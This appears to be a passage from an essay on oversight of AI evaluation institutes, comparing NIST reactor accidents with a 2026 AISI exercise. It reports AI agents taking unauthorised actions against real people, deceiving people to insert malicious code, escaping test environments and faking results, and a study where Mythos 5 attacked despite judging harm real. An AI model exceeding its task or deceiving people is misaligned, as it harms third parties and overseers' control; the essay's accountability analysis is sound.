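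The second accident happened on 3 February 2021 at NIST's research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Operators had left one fuel element unlatched when they refuelled the reactor the month before. As they brought the reactor up to power, the element overheated and part of it melted, releasing radioactive material into the cooling water and the building. Radiation doses to staff and the public stayed below legal limits.

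The causes NIST found included inadequate training, written procedures that left out necessary steps, supervisors who did not enforce the existing procedures, and poor tools for checking the latches. The commission investigated separately and criticised the reactor's safety culture. It approved a restart in March 2023, 25 months after the accident.

Ideally, a quality system would have caught most of these problems. NIST had procedures, committees and decades of experience at both sites, but people had become used to the danger.

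### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI had a comparable experience in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. In ten attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (in nine of its 43 attempts) and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (in one of its 35). In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

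AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, so it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The agents therefore did not break out of anything. AISI had accepted the risk of this setup with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The instructions for some attempts were also wrong, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

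The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended the attempts and isolated the machines. Detection took three days and relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring evaluations as they ran. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

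Three weeks earlier, the AI Security Institute had reported that it spent two weeks searching its research platform for faulty settings, with help from AI models. It found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The search was worth doing, but looking for accidental faults is unlikely to lead anyone to question internet access that the institute has granted on purpose.

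AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, and helped to remove what the agents had left behind. It also contacted other people affected. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that the accompanying 35-page technical report listed five possible contributing factors, several of them AISI's own choices.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation work.

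- *Internet access.* Staff now have to justify it each time, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- *Monitoring.* AISI watches evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block an action outside the task.
- *Design.* Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

The pause lasted about nine weeks. AISI also said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Such audits can miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts after agents broke into real systems during tests, and reported three incidents in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material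 for an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### Who investigated

| Accident | Investigators | Could an outsider keep the work stopped? | Time until restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium spill, 2008 | NIST, outside experts, the nuclear regulator and a government commission | Yes | Plutonium work never resumed |
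| Reactor fuel failure, 2021 | NIST and the nuclear regulator | Yes | 25 months |
| AISI's agents, 2026 | AISI and, separately, Anthropic | No | About nine weeks for most work |

The restart times aren't directly comparable, because NIST had to clean molten fuel out of its reactor and AISI had no similar cleanup to do. The more important difference is in the third column. NIST had to satisfy a regulator that the reactor was safe, while AISI set its own conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them. The NCSC's help makes that decision more credible, but the NCSC is also part of the British government, and it is not well placed to judge fixes it helped design.

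AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident, but no such review had appeared by early December. On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published separate studies of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The two organisations had different reasons to be lenient, since a fault in the test would embarrass AISI and a fault in the model would embarrass Anthropic. A reader can therefore learn more by comparing the two accounts than from either alone.

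In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the most convenient explanation for both, that the model thought everything was a simulation. Working for AISI, they recreated the evaluation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its reasons were bad. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less marked results. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

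A defensive institute would not have published a finding this critical. But the study concentrates on the model. An outside investigator might have spent longer on AISI itself, asking, for example, who had approved the internet access and whether anyone had objected.

Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected this summer's incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful models. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, given how much of the blame it accepted. But an institute can't dispel the suspicion by investigating itself, however thoroughly.

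Outside investigations of AI companies show how much the terms matter. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's report on the case, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, and that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

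METR had weaker terms when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they saw only the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. Anthropic used neither power, and METR's conclusions did not change. Disclosing these terms is good practice, but if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those the company finds acceptable.

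METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine training data. It addressed this request to AI companies, but the argument applies equally to a government institute that runs the same models with the safeguards off.

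### A flawed test, published with its flaw

Some of AISI's errors are not accidents of this kind. On 1 December, it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest mock company network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

A fault in a router's settings gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended. It let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to the technical report quoted in Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI also listed other limits on the result. The network was small, had no human defenders and lacked one of the protections found on real Windows systems because that protection had clashed with the simulation software.

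Because of the router fault, AISI can't say from these runs that the models would have broken in from the intended starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the fault can't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded, so the finding that capability has risen quickly is less affected than the finding about this particular network. The runs may also understate the models' abilities, since AISI notes that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results.

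Publishing was the right decision, because companies could use the warning and readers could discount the part of the result that the stated flaw affects. A metrologist would still want a new measurement. Zorz gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so ten runs of each with the router repaired would cost about $6,000 in computing. If AISI ran them at the same time, most would finish within two days.

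### A checking routine and its price

An AI institute could take four habits from all this. The staff times below are rough estimates.

The first is to repeat work blind. For any result that a government may act on, a colleague who doesn't know the original score reruns a share of the tests from the written instructions. At AISI's December prices, ten repeats cost between $1,700 and $4,300 and take a few days of the colleague's time.

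The institute should also sometimes test its staff without telling them. A quality officer could give them an old model with a well-established score, under a code name, as if it were new. If the model normally succeeds in 80% of attempts, it would succeed five times or fewer in ten attempts only about 3% of the time, so staff should look for faults when that happens. If a broken tool had halved the success rate to 40%, this rule would detect the problem about 83% of the time. It would detect a fall to 60% only about 37% of the time, so one disguised test can't rule out a modest fault. Four tests a year, each taking two people two days, would use 16 person-days. Staff may resent being tricked, and some will recognise an old model by its style.

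Next, two evaluators from another institute could spend a week watching a real evaluation and another week writing a public report. This would take 20 working days of the visitors' time and perhaps five of their hosts'. The host institute would have to reveal some of its methods, and reviewers would need security clearance for the most sensitive tests. Two institutes should not review each other, so that no reviewer is assessing people who will later assess them.

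Of the ways an institute can correct its own work, keeping a public log of corrections takes the least time. Half a day a month should be enough. Each entry gives the date, what was wrong, how it affected the conclusion and who noticed, much like the revision history on a NIST certificate. The main drawback is embarrassment, because a journalist can count the entries. An institute that corrects itself often will look worse than one that never does, although funders should be more suspicious of an empty log than of a long one.

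Together these three would take one person about 47 working days a year, or a little over nine weeks, which even the American centre could spare.

An outside investigation takes more work, but is needed only after an accident. METR's three people spent six days at OpenAI. If an investigation with full access to logs, staff and models took three people a month, that would be about 12 person-weeks of skilled work, and the institute's own staff would lose time answering questions. The dangerous work would also have to stay paused, so some new models would come out untested. To shorten the pause, the investigator could decide within, say, two weeks whether the work can restart, and publish the full report later.

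Britain already has a model for such a body. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but it investigates independently and publishes its own findings. It investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. An AI institute could get much of this benefit through a contract that gives the investigator access to all relevant material and gives the institute no veto. The institute should sign the contract before anything goes wrong, because otherwise it would be choosing who judges a failure it already knows about.
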